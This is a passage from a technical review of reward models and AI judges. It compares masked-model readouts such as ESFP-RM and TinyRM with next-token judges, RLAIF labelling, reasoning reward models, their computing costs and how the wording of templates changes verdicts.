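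So the plain masked models did worse than a trained model that never received the premise. Ning and colleagues can't have trained them effectively for this task, so the gain of 33 to 38 points mainly measures how much an explanation helps an untrained model.

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) tested whether a trained model also benefits from explanations. For every sentence pair, small GPT-2 models wrote one explanation for each of the three labels. RoBERTa-base, a masked model, then received the sentences and the explanations. This is much like ESFP-RM, except that RoBERTa-base was fully trained and used a classification head.

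| RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 91.49 | 79.29 |
| Sentences and explanations | 90.73 to 91.12 | 72.91 to 77.07 |
| Explanations only | 84.13 to 88.11 | 54.95 to 61.33 |

The ranges cover different ways of combining the explanations. On SNLI, a trained model without explanations was about as accurate as Ning and colleagues' untrained models were with them, and adding explanations made the trained model slightly worse. On MNLI, which has more varied sentences and was not in the model's training data, explanations lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. This drop is concerning because ESFP-RM's main advantage is supposed to be on unfamiliar data. However, the GPT-2 models had also learned to write explanations only from SNLI, and many of their explanations for MNLI were wrong. A larger explainer with broader knowledge might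 do better.

### Explanations that reveal the label

The e-SNLI gain has a more serious problem, because the dataset's explanations largely contain the answer. Camburu and colleagues showed the people they hired the correct label before they wrote each explanation. In an example about a man leaning over a truck, the explanation for the entailment label is that this "implies that he is touching it". In another about a child on a swing next to a woman, the explanation for the neutral label is that "woman does not imply mother". A reader can guess both labels from the words "implies" and "does not imply" alone.

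Camburu and colleagues had the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total, rewritten. They then trained a classifier that received only the explanation. It predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time, more often than either masked model did in the later experiment when given the premise, the hypothesis and an explanation.

This accuracy depended on the writers knowing the label. When Camburu and colleagues replaced the human explanations with ones from a model that did not know the label, accuracy fell to about 82%, slightly below the 84% that the network without explanations achieved.

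Ning and colleagues print the explanation "a grin suggests happiness" for the woman with the grin. It reads like one of the human explanations in e-SNLI. If they used those throughout, their masked models could have reached 90% by recognising which label an explanation supports, with little understanding of the sentences. The experiment would then show that a masked model can extract a verdict from its input, but not that explanations help it reach one.

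### What is left of the case for explanations

ESFP-RM does not have this leak, because OPT writes both explanations for every response without knowing which response people preferred. So the higher accuracy on RMB is better evidence than the much larger gain on e-SNLI. But the plain masked models in the RMB comparison averaged only 50.55% and 54.52%, so they were probably untrained too. Their results don't show how much an explanation would add to a masked model already trained on preference pairs, such as TinyRM. A fair test would fine-tune the same masked model on the same pairs, once with explanations and once without.

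Explanations can provide useful evidence even when there is one for each side, because an explanation for a wrong verdict often has to include something implausible. Kumar and Talukdar give the example of an entailment explanation that reads "A dog is a cat", which is good evidence that the right label is contradiction. In their experiment, a model that received only the three generated explanations, one in favour of each label, reached 84 to 88% on SNLI.

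This should work less well for facts that a small masked model hasn't learned. To support the answer "Jacob Zuma", OPT would have to write that Zuma is the president of South Africa. A masked model that hasn't learned otherwise wouldn't detect the error. If OPT has learned the right name, the unfavourable explanation might mention Ramaphosa, but taking the maximum would usually discard that explanation.

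Alternatively, the explanation's content may hardly matter. An untrained masked model may give more sensible Yes and No probabilities when a sentence beginning with "because:" follows the blank, since the text then looks more like a question with an answer.

Kumar and Talukdar suspected something similar of their own model and tested it by shuffling the explanations. They replaced each sentence pair's explanations with ones written for other pairs but arguing for the same labels. In the simplest version of their method, accuracy fell only from about 92% to between 88% and 90%, so the model had barely used the explanations' content. It seems to have recognised from the style which label each explanation argued for, and then judged the sentences by themselves.

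They fixed this by adding mismatched explanations to the training data and teaching the model to score them lower than matching ones. Accuracy with the correct explanations stayed at about 91%, but shuffling them now reduced it to 32–35%, about what random guessing among three labels would give.

The style of ESFP-RM's explanations is just as easy to recognise. OPT was instructed not to restate the label, but also to argue that an answer is "helpful" or "unhelpful", and the printed explanations usually use one of these words in the first sentence. A simple test would be to shuffle the explanations, so that each response in RMB gets those that OPT wrote for a different response. If ESFP-RM still got about 60% right, it would be using the explanations mainly as a better template. If accuracy fell to that of the plain masked model, the content of the explanations would be responsible for the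 gain.

### The size and cost of the explainer

Ning and colleagues tested how good the explanations need to be. They used seven OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to write explanations, and had GPT-4o grade the explanations. As the explanations improved, ESFP-RM's accuracy and win rates rose markedly at first and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the method needs reasonable explanations but not excellent ones.

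The initial rise is some evidence that content matters, since all seven explainers received the same instructions. But very small models follow instructions badly, and an explanation that supports the wrong side or is off topic would lower accuracy even if the masked model used only the explanation's general stance. The levelling off may be specific to OPT, which dates from 2022. A newer model with one or two billion parameters might write better explanations than a much larger OPT model.

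The explainer's size matters because ESFP-RM has to run it for every response it scores. Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens, a response 250, an explanation 100 and OPT's instructions 200. OPT handles 650 tokens for each explanation, or 1,300 per response. The masked model handles about 930 tokens in its two passes. A conventional reward model would read only the 350 tokens of the prompt and response. If computation again grows with parameters times tokens, ESFP-RM with BERT-large (about 340 million parameters) compares as follows with a conventional reward model of 8 billion parameters.

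| OPT explainer | Computation per response (conventional 8B model = 1) |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.17 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.72 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 6.1 |
| 30 billion | 14 |
| 175 billion | 81 |

By this estimate, ESFP-RM saves computation only with the two smallest explainers, although Ning and colleagues describe it as lightweight. The 6.7-billion-parameter explainer accounts for more than 95% of the computation, so replacing BERT-large with a smaller masked model would barely reduce the total.

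A developer could cut OPT's computation by about 40% by having it process the instructions, prompt and response once for both explanations, or by half by having it write only the favourable one. Even so, OPT has to write each explanation one token at a time. With two explanations per response, best-of-N sampling with 16 responses needs 32 explanations before the user receives an answer, and reinforcement learning with 16 samples per prompt needs 32 for every training prompt.

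The developer could also run the masked model without an explanation first, and call the explainer only when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. This would require a masked model whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. An untrained model with an accuracy near 50% is unlikely to meet this requirement, so the developer would have to fine-tune it on preference pairs after all.

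## Putting the same question to a next-token model

ESFP-RM needs two models because a masked model can't write its own explanations. A next-token model can write the explanation and also give the verdict. A developer can read that verdict in almost the same way as from a masked token, provided the template ends where the verdict should stand. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 models and ended their template with "Preferred Response=". In that form, the South African pair would look roughly like this:

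> Which response is more correct?
> Do you know who the South African president is?
> Response 1: Jacob Zuma
> Response 2: As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President…
> Preferred Response=

The developer compares the scores the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. The softmax, the training loss, the log-odds and the correction for position bias work as they do with a masked token.

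### What reading from left to right changes

A masked model can fill a blank anywhere, so Pan's closing line could also be "Choice [MASK] is the better option". A next-token model needs the blank at the end, after any explanation.

The order of the other parts matters too. If the criterion comes after the responses, each response has the same hidden states whether the criterion is safety or politeness, and only the last few tokens can depend on it. In a pair, only the second response's hidden states can depend on the other response, so swapping the two changes what information goes into each. This is a plausible source of position bias, which Lee and colleagues found in PaLM 2, especially in the smaller versions. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

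T5-type models fall between masked models and next-token models. Their encoder computes hidden states for the whole input with access in both directions, and their decoder uses those states to write the output from left to right. During pretraining, T5's decoder learned to write out passages that had been replaced with placeholders in the input. A T5 judge therefore has two-way access to the prompt and responses, like ModernBERT, but its verdict is the first token the decoder writes.

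### Two judges built on T5

*SteamSHP-Large* is a T5-type reward model with 780 million parameters. Its template contains a post, response A and response B, and ends with "Which response is better? RESPONSE", after which the model predicts A or B as the next token. Stanford NLP trained it on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on SHP, the collection of Reddit preferences that Ning and colleagues used as a test.

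The next-token model agrees with the human preference in 72.0% of test pairs, averaged over 19 domains, from 66.6% on baking to 82.3% on social science. The twelve reward models in the ESFP-RM comparison scored only 51 to 54% on SHP, probably because they had never learned what Reddit readers like, since the 72.0% result shows that these preferences are at least partly predictable. The preferences may partly reflect length, though. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement in the resulting language models after correcting for length.

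SteamSHP can also score a single response. The developer puts it in slot A, puts a lone full stop in slot B, and uses the probability of "A" as the score. If position bias is additive, the log-odds are

$$s_A - s_{\text{empty}} + b,$$

where $s_{\text{empty}}$ and the bias $b$ are the same for every response, so neither affects the ranking. Ranking responses this way lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point compared with showing both at once. Direct comparison thus seems to add little when the responses are ordinary advice, while the Llama 3 results from RewardBench suggested a gain of around 8 points on reasoning, where one wrong operator can decide the matter.

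Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, used T5 to grade generated text on several criteria, each with its own yes-or-no question. Their model, UniEval, answers questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For one muddled summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane, UniEval gave 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence, while human experts gave 1.00 and 0.00 on the same scale.

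Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval without human ratings, using reference summaries as good examples and damaged copies of them as bad ones. One way they damaged a copy was to replace a sentence with one from a different summary. On a benchmark of human-rated summaries, UniEval's average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.474 (1 would mean an identical ranking), compared with 0.385 for the best earlier evaluator of this kind.

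Before this training, UniEval was trained on 185,523 yes/no questions from other tasks, and without them the correlation was 0.422. A little under half of the questions came from natural language inference. This modestly supports Ning and colleagues' idea that skill at inference carries over to judging.

### Sparrow's rule model

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They fine-tuned Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter next-token model, to detect violations. Its template consists of the conversation, the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule" with the rule in quotation marks, and then "Answer:". Training raises the probability of "Yes" or "No", whichever matches the human rating. For general preferences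 between responses, Glaese and colleagues used a conventional reward model with a new head.

The baseline for the rule model was a general classifier with a new head and no rule in its input. Both had to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. The rule model assessed each rule separately, and the highest violation probability was the conversation's score. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violating conversation gets a higher violation score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, was 0.85 for the rule model and 0.77 for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69.

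This looks like the advantage that Schick and Schütze found for the old head on small datasets, since training and testing together used only 538 conversations. But the two classifiers also differed in whether the input named the rule, and the rule model could learn from a separate label for each rule, while the general classifier got one label per conversation. The result supports the combination of these differences, and the readout may have contributed little.

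Sparrow's template puts the rule after the conversation. Because the model reads left to right, the conversation's hidden states don't depend on the rule, so the model computes them once and reuses them for every rule. A masked model has to process the whole conversation again whenever the rule changes.

### Next-token models as labellers

A next-token model can also label preference pairs in place of people. Developers then train an ordinary reward model on those labels, an approach known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liu and colleagues' review of RLHF describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that a model does. The main questions are how well the two probabilities match and how the model's biases affect later training.

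In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used this approach to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. They gave a pretrained model a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each pair. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The template ended with "The answer is:", and they used the model's probabilities for the two options as labels for 182,831 pairs. They also added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities.

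Bai and colleagues kept the probabilities as labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1, and this gave much better results. If the label says that A is better with probability $q$, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

A label of 0.60 trains the reward model toward a score difference of 0.41, and a label of 0.99 toward a difference of 4.6. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, nearly all its labels came out close to 0 or 1, because it had usually named the winner in its reasoning and the final token repeated that choice. The assistant then learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by moving every label into the range from 0.40 to 0.60. This limits score differences to 0.41 but throws away most of the information about which verdicts are clear and which are close.

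A less wasteful remedy is to sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities. If $e$ stands for an explanation of the pair $x$, the probability that takes all possible explanations into account is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, e).$$

Each term $P(A \mid x, e)$ may be close to 0 or 1, but if seven of ten explanations lead to A, the average is about 0.7. Averaging restores a usable confidence but requires writing ten explanations.

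Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels can replace human ones by training some language models with AI labels and others with human labels. People preferred the AI-labelled version to a model without reinforcement learning in 71% of comparisons on summaries and 63% on helpfulness. The figures for the human-labelled version were 73% and 64%. People judged 88% of the AI-labelled version's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled version. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

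Larger labellers agreed with people more often. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice in 78.0% of pairs, a smaller one in 73.8%, and the smallest in 62.7%. Yet labels from the smallest model produced a language model that won 68% of comparisons against the same baseline, not significantly less than 71%. Errors in single labels can partly cancel out over a large dataset. An accuracy near 60%, like that of ESFP-RM, may therefore be more useful in reinforcement learning than it sounds, as long as the errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

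Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the separate reward model. In this version, the smallest PaLM 2 rated each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward came from the expected rating,

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i).$$

If the model gives "7" and "8" probabilities of 0.5 each, the rating is 7.5. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a language model trained with these ratings as its reward to summaries from one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same labeller. Two suspected reasons are that the reward model loses some of the labeller's ability and that it goes out of date as the language model's responses change during training.

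### What reasoning adds to a single-token verdict

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the pointwise version to check solutions to problems. Its template ends with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". Training raises that probability for correct solutions and raises the probability of "No" for incorrect ones. This is almost the same as fine-tuning a plain masked model on Ning and colleagues' template. The paper's argument for using a next-token model is that the verdict remains one token among others, so the model can still learn to solve problems, or to write out a check of the solution before it answers.

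How much written reasoning helps depends heavily on whether the model has been trained as a judge. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 without such training. With a short instruction, reasoning raised its agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks. With a detailed instruction, the gain was between 0 and 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

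*Generative Reward Models* (2024) reports far larger gains for Llama 3.1 8B, which was also untrained as a judge. When the model gave a direct verdict, it was right on 52.25% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and on 60.60% of RewardBench. When it reasoned several times and combined the results, it reached 67.75% and 75.18%. Its direct verdicts on UltraFeedback were hardly better than guessing, so it had more room to improve than the large PaLM 2.

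Training on UltraFeedback removed the advantage. A model trained to give the verdict directly scored around 73 to 74% on held-out pairs, as did a conventional Bradley-Terry model. A model trained to reason first, by favouring explanations that led to the right verdict over ones that didn't, scored 73.9%. One that only imitated successful explanations stayed at 67.4%. Kumar and Talukdar found much the same with RoBERTa, which gained nothing from explanations on the dataset it was trained on.

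The reasoning reward models of 2025 were trained differently. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the model receives a criterion and two responses, writes an explanation, and names the better response. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if its verdict matches the human label. No one has to write or grade explanations, because training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to end in the right verdict. *Omni-Reward* trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on only 10,000 examples.

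*RM-R1* (2025) also trains its models to reason before the verdict. As *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) explains, RM-R1 first writes a set of grading criteria for the case at hand and then applies them. The paper compares the results with those of conventional reward models:

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (one score, no reasoning) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
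| RM-R1 from Qwen Instruct, 7B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen Instruct, 32B | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1 from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |

At about the same size, the DeepSeek-distilled version of RM-R1 is 23 points ahead of the conventional model on maths but 5 points behind on chat and 10 behind on safety. This makes sense, since a model can check a calculation by redoing it but has no similar way to decide which of two polite answers a person will like. The models also differ in their starting point and training data, so reasoning may not explain all of these gaps.

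The same comparison includes steerlm-70b, probably the 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model that Pan's reasoning specialist matched on RewardBench. It scored 53.0% on maths and 49.3% on code, which is about chance. So a reward model can score 90% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and still fail on harder ones. It is not known whether TinyRM's accuracy would also drop this far.

The starting model seems to matter a lot. The DeepSeek-distilled models had already learned to reason at length before they were trained as judges, and at 32 billion parameters they averaged almost 5 points more than the models built from Qwen Instruct. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a similar recipe failed with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and worked only with a related model that had been trained to reason. But prior reasoning training isn't always required, since *Omni-Reward* and RM-R1 started from ordinary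 instruction-following models.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses still more computation for each verdict. The model writes its own principles and critiques, then scores each response. It does this several times in parallel, and the scores are combined by voting. The paper reports that extra samples improved results more than using a larger model, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

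Repeated sampling doesn't always help. Bai and colleagues found a small improvement from averaging five explanations, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement with people. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek-GRM, unlike PaLM 2, was trained for this use. Sampling also requires some randomness in the wording, which can make each explanation slightly worse than the single most probable one.

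All these scores for reasoning judges date from 2024 and 2025. Language models have since become much better at maths and code, so reasoning judges built on current models would probably score higher on such pairs. In January 2026, *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* still described reasoning reward models as little explored for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

### The cost of a verdict

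A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. That is 0.8 billion operations per token for a masked model with 0.4 billion parameters, and 140 billion for a next-token model with 70 billion. With a prompt of 200 tokens and two responses of 500, one comparison costs roughly as follows, in trillions of operations:

| Judge | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
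| Masked, 0.4B | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Next-token, 8B, single-token verdict | 19 | 38 |
| Next-token, 8B, one explanation of 500 tokens | 27 | 54 |
| Next-token, 70B, single-token verdict | 168 | 336 |
| Next-token, 70B, one explanation of 500 tokens | 238 | 476 |
| Next-token, 70B, eight explanations of 500 tokens | 728 | 1,456 |

The estimate leaves out the extra computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text. SteamSHP has 780 million parameters but needs about as much computation as the masked model with 400 million, because the input passes only through SteamSHP's encoder, which has roughly half of its parameters.

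One explanation adds only about 40% to the number of operations, but it can add much more to the waiting time. A model processes all 1,200 input tokens at once but writes the 500 tokens of an explanation one at a time. For each new token, the hardware has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which total 140 gigabytes for a 70B model in a 16-bit format. A busy service can share each read among many requests by processing them together, but each user still waits for 500 steps.

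In best-of-N sampling, judging the responses can take more computation than writing them. A 70B chatbot that writes 16 responses of 500 tokens performs about 1,150 trillion operations. A knockout tournament that judges each pair in both orders takes 30 readings. The masked model would add 29 trillion operations, or 2.5%. An 8B judge with single-token verdicts would add half as many operations as writing the responses took, and a 70B judge would add more than four times as many.

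The gap narrows when a developer needs many verdicts on the same text. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and each of 23 rules, with its question, has 30. A next-token model that reuses the conversation's hidden states, as Sparrow's does, processes 1,690 tokens in total. The masked model processes 23,690 because it has to process the conversation again for each rule. It needs 19 trillion operations, compared with 27 trillion for an 8B next-token model, so the smaller model almost loses its advantage. But if the rules never change, a developer could give the masked model a new head with 23 outputs and get every verdict in one pass.

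A next-token judge can also save memory by sharing layers with the chatbot. Glaese and colleagues froze the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and shared them between the chatbot and its reward models, so each additional judge took up memory for only 16 layers. A masked model can't share layers with a chatbot, but it takes up only 0.8 gigabytes, so sharing would save little.

### When a small masked model is the better choice

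A small masked model makes most sense when the criterion is fixed, there are many labelled pairs, and the service needs a verdict for every request. The labels can come from a large next-token model. Pan used 279,200 pairs for the all-domain model. Labelling that many with a 70B model, with a single-token verdict for each pair in both orders, would take about 94 million trillion operations. Replacing the 70B judge with the masked model in the tournament above saves about 5,000 trillion operations per request, so the total saving would exceed the computation used for labelling after roughly 19,000 requests. But the small model may not learn everything its labeller can do, and the 60% preference for direct ratings in Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests some loss is likely.

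A larger judge also helps little if nobody can predict the preferences from the text. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between answers from two capable chatbots on topics they wanted to learn about. Without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4 31B did little better than guessing on these 695 comparisons. Reward models trained on the text reached about 55% accuracy, whatever their size. Adding data on how people moved their mouse and eyes while reading raised accuracy to 64%. When both answers are good in ordinary chat, a developer may gain more from better signals than from a better text-based judge.

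A next-token model is the better choice when the judge has to reason, as with the maths pairs on which RM-R1 did well. It also suits criteria that have no labelled pairs yet, provided the model is large enough, because the direct verdicts of Llama 3.1 8B without further training were close to guessing on UltraFeedback. A large model is also better for questions that depend on specialised facts, because a 400-million-parameter encoder has learned fewer of them.

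A service with both kinds of request can use both kinds of judge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines conventional and generative reward models for efficiency, and a masked model could fill the fast role in a similar system. If it handled every comparison in both orders and passed the closest 10% to a 70B model that writes an explanation, the average compute per comparison would be about 50 trillion operations, compared with 476 trillion for sending everything to the large model. The saving is worthwhile only if most of the masked model's mistakes are among the pairs it passes on, because a confident error, such as one about who the South African president is, would never reach the larger model.

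## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

Masked models and next-token models both answer a question that a developer wrote and could have worded in many other ways. A template can vary in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Which response is more correct?" becomes "Which response is shorter?" | Yes, if the other response fits the new criterion better |
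| Paraphrase of the criterion | "Which response is more correct?" becomes "Which response is more accurate?" | No |
| Label words | "0" and "1" become "A" and "B" | No |
| Layout | The instruction prefix moves from the top to just before the closing sentence | No |

In the South African pair, the answer that names Ramaphosa is more correct and the answer that names Zuma is shorter, so the verdict should depend on which criterion the question uses. It should not change when "correct" is replaced with "accurate", or "0" with "A", because those changes don't affect which answer is better.

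It isn't always clear whether two wordings state the same criterion. "Select the best response." and "Which response is more correct?" seem interchangeable for an arithmetic problem, but they can call for different verdicts when a curt right answer is compared with a friendly wrong one. An experiment that treats them as equivalent could count a sensible change of verdict as an error.

The number of changed verdicts also depends on how many pairs in the test have log-odds near 0. Suppose a new wording adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choice 0 in every pair. A pair at −0.2 moves to 0.2, so its verdict changes, while a pair at 2.0 moves to 2.4 and keeps its verdict.

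A new wording can also change the position bias without changing the preference. In the earlier example, response A had log-odds of 1.0 as choice 0 and −0.2 as choice 1, which gave a preference of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6. If another wording produced log-odds of 0.3 and 0.5, the preference would still be 0.4, but the bias would be −0.1, and the verdict with A as choice 1 would change from B to A.

### Label words and templates in masked models

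The most direct evidence on masked models comes from text classification. Gao and colleagues put "It was [MASK]." after each film review, changed only the label words, and trained RoBERTa-large separately with each set of words. They used 16 reviews per label and repeated each run on five random samples of reviews.

| Word for a positive review | Word for a negative review | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over draws |
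|---|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat | dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog | cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible | great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| New classification head | | 81.4 | 3.8 |

Using "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which could be chance with five draws. So 32 labelled reviews were enough to teach the model two arbitrary labels. The result with the words swapped is harder to explain, because neither assignment means anything. Accuracy varied so much between draws that luck could account for much of the 5-point difference, though "cat" may also be closer to praise in the pretrained weights.

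Swapping "great" and "terrible" is worse than using meaningless words because the swap reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the model starts out wrong. If the pretrained model gives an enthusiastic review log-odds of 2 in favour of "great", the normal assignment starts with a probability of 0.88 for the right label and a loss of 0.13. The swapped assignment starts with a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13, so training first has to undo what the model already does well. This mostly worked, since the average of 83.2% is no worse than with a new head, but the large standard deviation suggests that it worked much better with some draws than with others.

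Gao and colleagues also varied the template on SNLI, the sentence-pair task. Their usual template places the mask between the two sentences, so a contradictory pair reads something like "A man is asleep? No, a man is running." The label words are "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction.

| Change to the template or label words | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2 |
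| Full stop instead of question mark | 76.2 |
| No comma after the mask | 74.9 |
| Mask after both sentences, with no punctuation added | 65.8 |
| The two sentences swapped | 62.9 |
| Label words rotated ("Maybe", "No", "Yes") | 60.6 |
| New classification head | 48.4 |

The effects of the punctuation changes are within the variation between draws, which had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. The larger drops are real, but not all of them come from layout alone. Swapping the sentences changes the question, because "a man is running" implies "a person is moving", but the reverse isn't true.

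The 11-point drop with the mask at the end is little evidence against templates like Pan's, in which a proper sentence leads up to a final mask. The SNLI template had only the two sentences before the mask, so no words indicated what kind of answer belonged there. Pan's closing line, "The better option is choice [MASK]", makes that clear.

*Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) found a similar pattern with two smaller models, RoBERTa-Base and ELECTRA-Base. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced tokens instead of filling masks, so the method writes all the label words into the text and picks the one the model rates as most likely to be original. On film reviews, "great" and "terrible" or "good" and "bad" always did better than "dog" and "cat" or a pair with its labels swapped. Accuracy also varied slightly with the template, even when only a punctuation mark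 changed, and the paper found no general principle for choosing one. Some of the small differences could again be chance, because there were so few labelled examples.

Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested how much the instruction matters, using more than 30 templates for sentence-pair inference. Some templates described the task properly, some described a different task, and some contained an irrelevant sentence. The models, which included the masked model ALBERT, learned about as fast with many of the irrelevant or misleading templates as with the good ones. The choice of label words mattered more than the wording of the instruction.

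These results are compatible with the large template effects that Gao and colleagues found on SNLI, because they moved the mask, the sentences and the label words but wrote no misleading instructions. Together, the findings suggest that a masked model with a few dozen labelled examples benefits from sensible label words and a natural place for the mask, but makes surprisingly little use of the instruction's meaning.

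### What training does to the effect

The loss depends on how well the model tells the training examples apart. The template adds the same text to every example, so it can't directly help with that. It can only give the model a better or worse starting point, which matters less the longer training goes on.

Le Scao and Rush's experiment with first names fits this account. Replacing "yes" and "no" with random names had a large effect on a very small dataset and almost none on a very large one. Each of TinyRM's specialists trained on at least tens of thousands of pairs, so if preference pairs behave like sentence pairs, paraphrasing the question or changing the label words should have little effect on the specialists' accuracy.

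Two templates can give equal accuracy but different verdicts. Two models that are both right on 90% of pairs can disagree on up to 20% of them, and would disagree on 18% if their errors were independent. The classification results include only accuracy, so they don't show how many verdicts depend on the template. To measure this, a researcher would have to compare models trained with different templates, and also models trained with the same template but different random seeds, because those would disagree on some pairs too. Only the additional disagreement between models with different templates would be due to the wording.

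In these experiments, each model also used the same template for training and testing, as a developer normally would. The more relevant question is therefore whether training with a different template would have produced a better model. Changing the template after training is a separate issue, because the model has adapted to one exact text and even a harmless paraphrase is unfamiliar.

Training with a constant prefix can also make the model less sensitive to which criterion the question names, the one kind of sensitivity to wording that a developer wants. If every training pair includes the question "Which response is safer?" and the label always marks the safer response, the model can reach a low loss without using the question. It might then still choose the safer response when the question is changed to "Which response is more polite?"

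Training teaches the model to use the criterion only if the right answer depends on it, for example when the same pair appears under two criteria with opposite labels. Sparrow's rule model had training data of this kind, since one conversation could break one rule and follow another. UniEval's training examples similarly combined texts with questions about different qualities.

### TinyRM's instruction prefixes

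Pan's search selected these prefixes for the specialists:

| Domain | Large model (400M) | Base model (150M) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Select the best response." | "Which response is the most helpful, relevant, and correct?" |
| Reasoning | "Which response is more correct?" | "Select the best response." |
| Safety | "Which response is safer?" | "Which response is safer?" |

The all-domain model used the best domain-specific prefix for each part of its data. It was therefore trained on several criteria, but each criterion appeared only with pairs from its own domain. The model could recognise a safety pair from the prompt and responses, so it still didn't have to use the prefix.

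The search varied the prefix together with the learning rate, the number of frozen layers and the use of DoRA, so the table can't support the conclusion that a specific question works best for safety or that a larger model makes better use of one for reasoning. For instance, the two reasoning specialists differ in size, learning rate and share of frozen layers as well as in their prefix.

The agreement on safety is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it could be chance. Pan doesn't say how many prefixes the search could choose from. If each domain had three suitable ones and the wording made no difference, the two sizes would still agree in one domain out of three on average, which is how often they did agree.

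Bayesian search can also skew the comparison between prefixes. It returns to settings that did well early, so a prefix that happened to be part of a good early run gets more attempts than the others. If 15 of 20 runs used one prefix and 5 used another, the best run would have the more common prefix 75% of the time even if both were equally good.

The candidates also differed in their criteria. "Best" is broader than "more correct", though both should lead to the same verdict on the reasoning pairs. The most specific reasoning prefix that Pan prints, "Determine the best choice based on mathematical or programmatic accuracy", appears only as an example of the format, and neither reasoning specialist ended up with it. The paper gives no scores for the rejected prefixes, so the difference between first and last place could be 5 points or 0.1.

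### Paraphrases and prompted judges

Prompted judges are next-token models that have not been trained on the template, so they rely on the instruction alone. In 2023, Lee and colleagues compared a short instruction with a detailed one that explained what raters should look for. When the largest PaLM 2 gave direct verdicts, the detailed instruction raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. These differences are small, but changes in individual verdicts can offset each other in an average. The detailed instruction also adds to the criterion as well as rewording it.

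Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, counted how often rewording the question changed the verdict. They tested 25 language models from eight companies as judges, using 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Depending on the task, the judge decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two responses.

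Each task had five templates, and each item appeared in two of them. A judge might receive "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and then "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." For pairs of responses, one template had the judge choose "the better response" and another "the stronger response".

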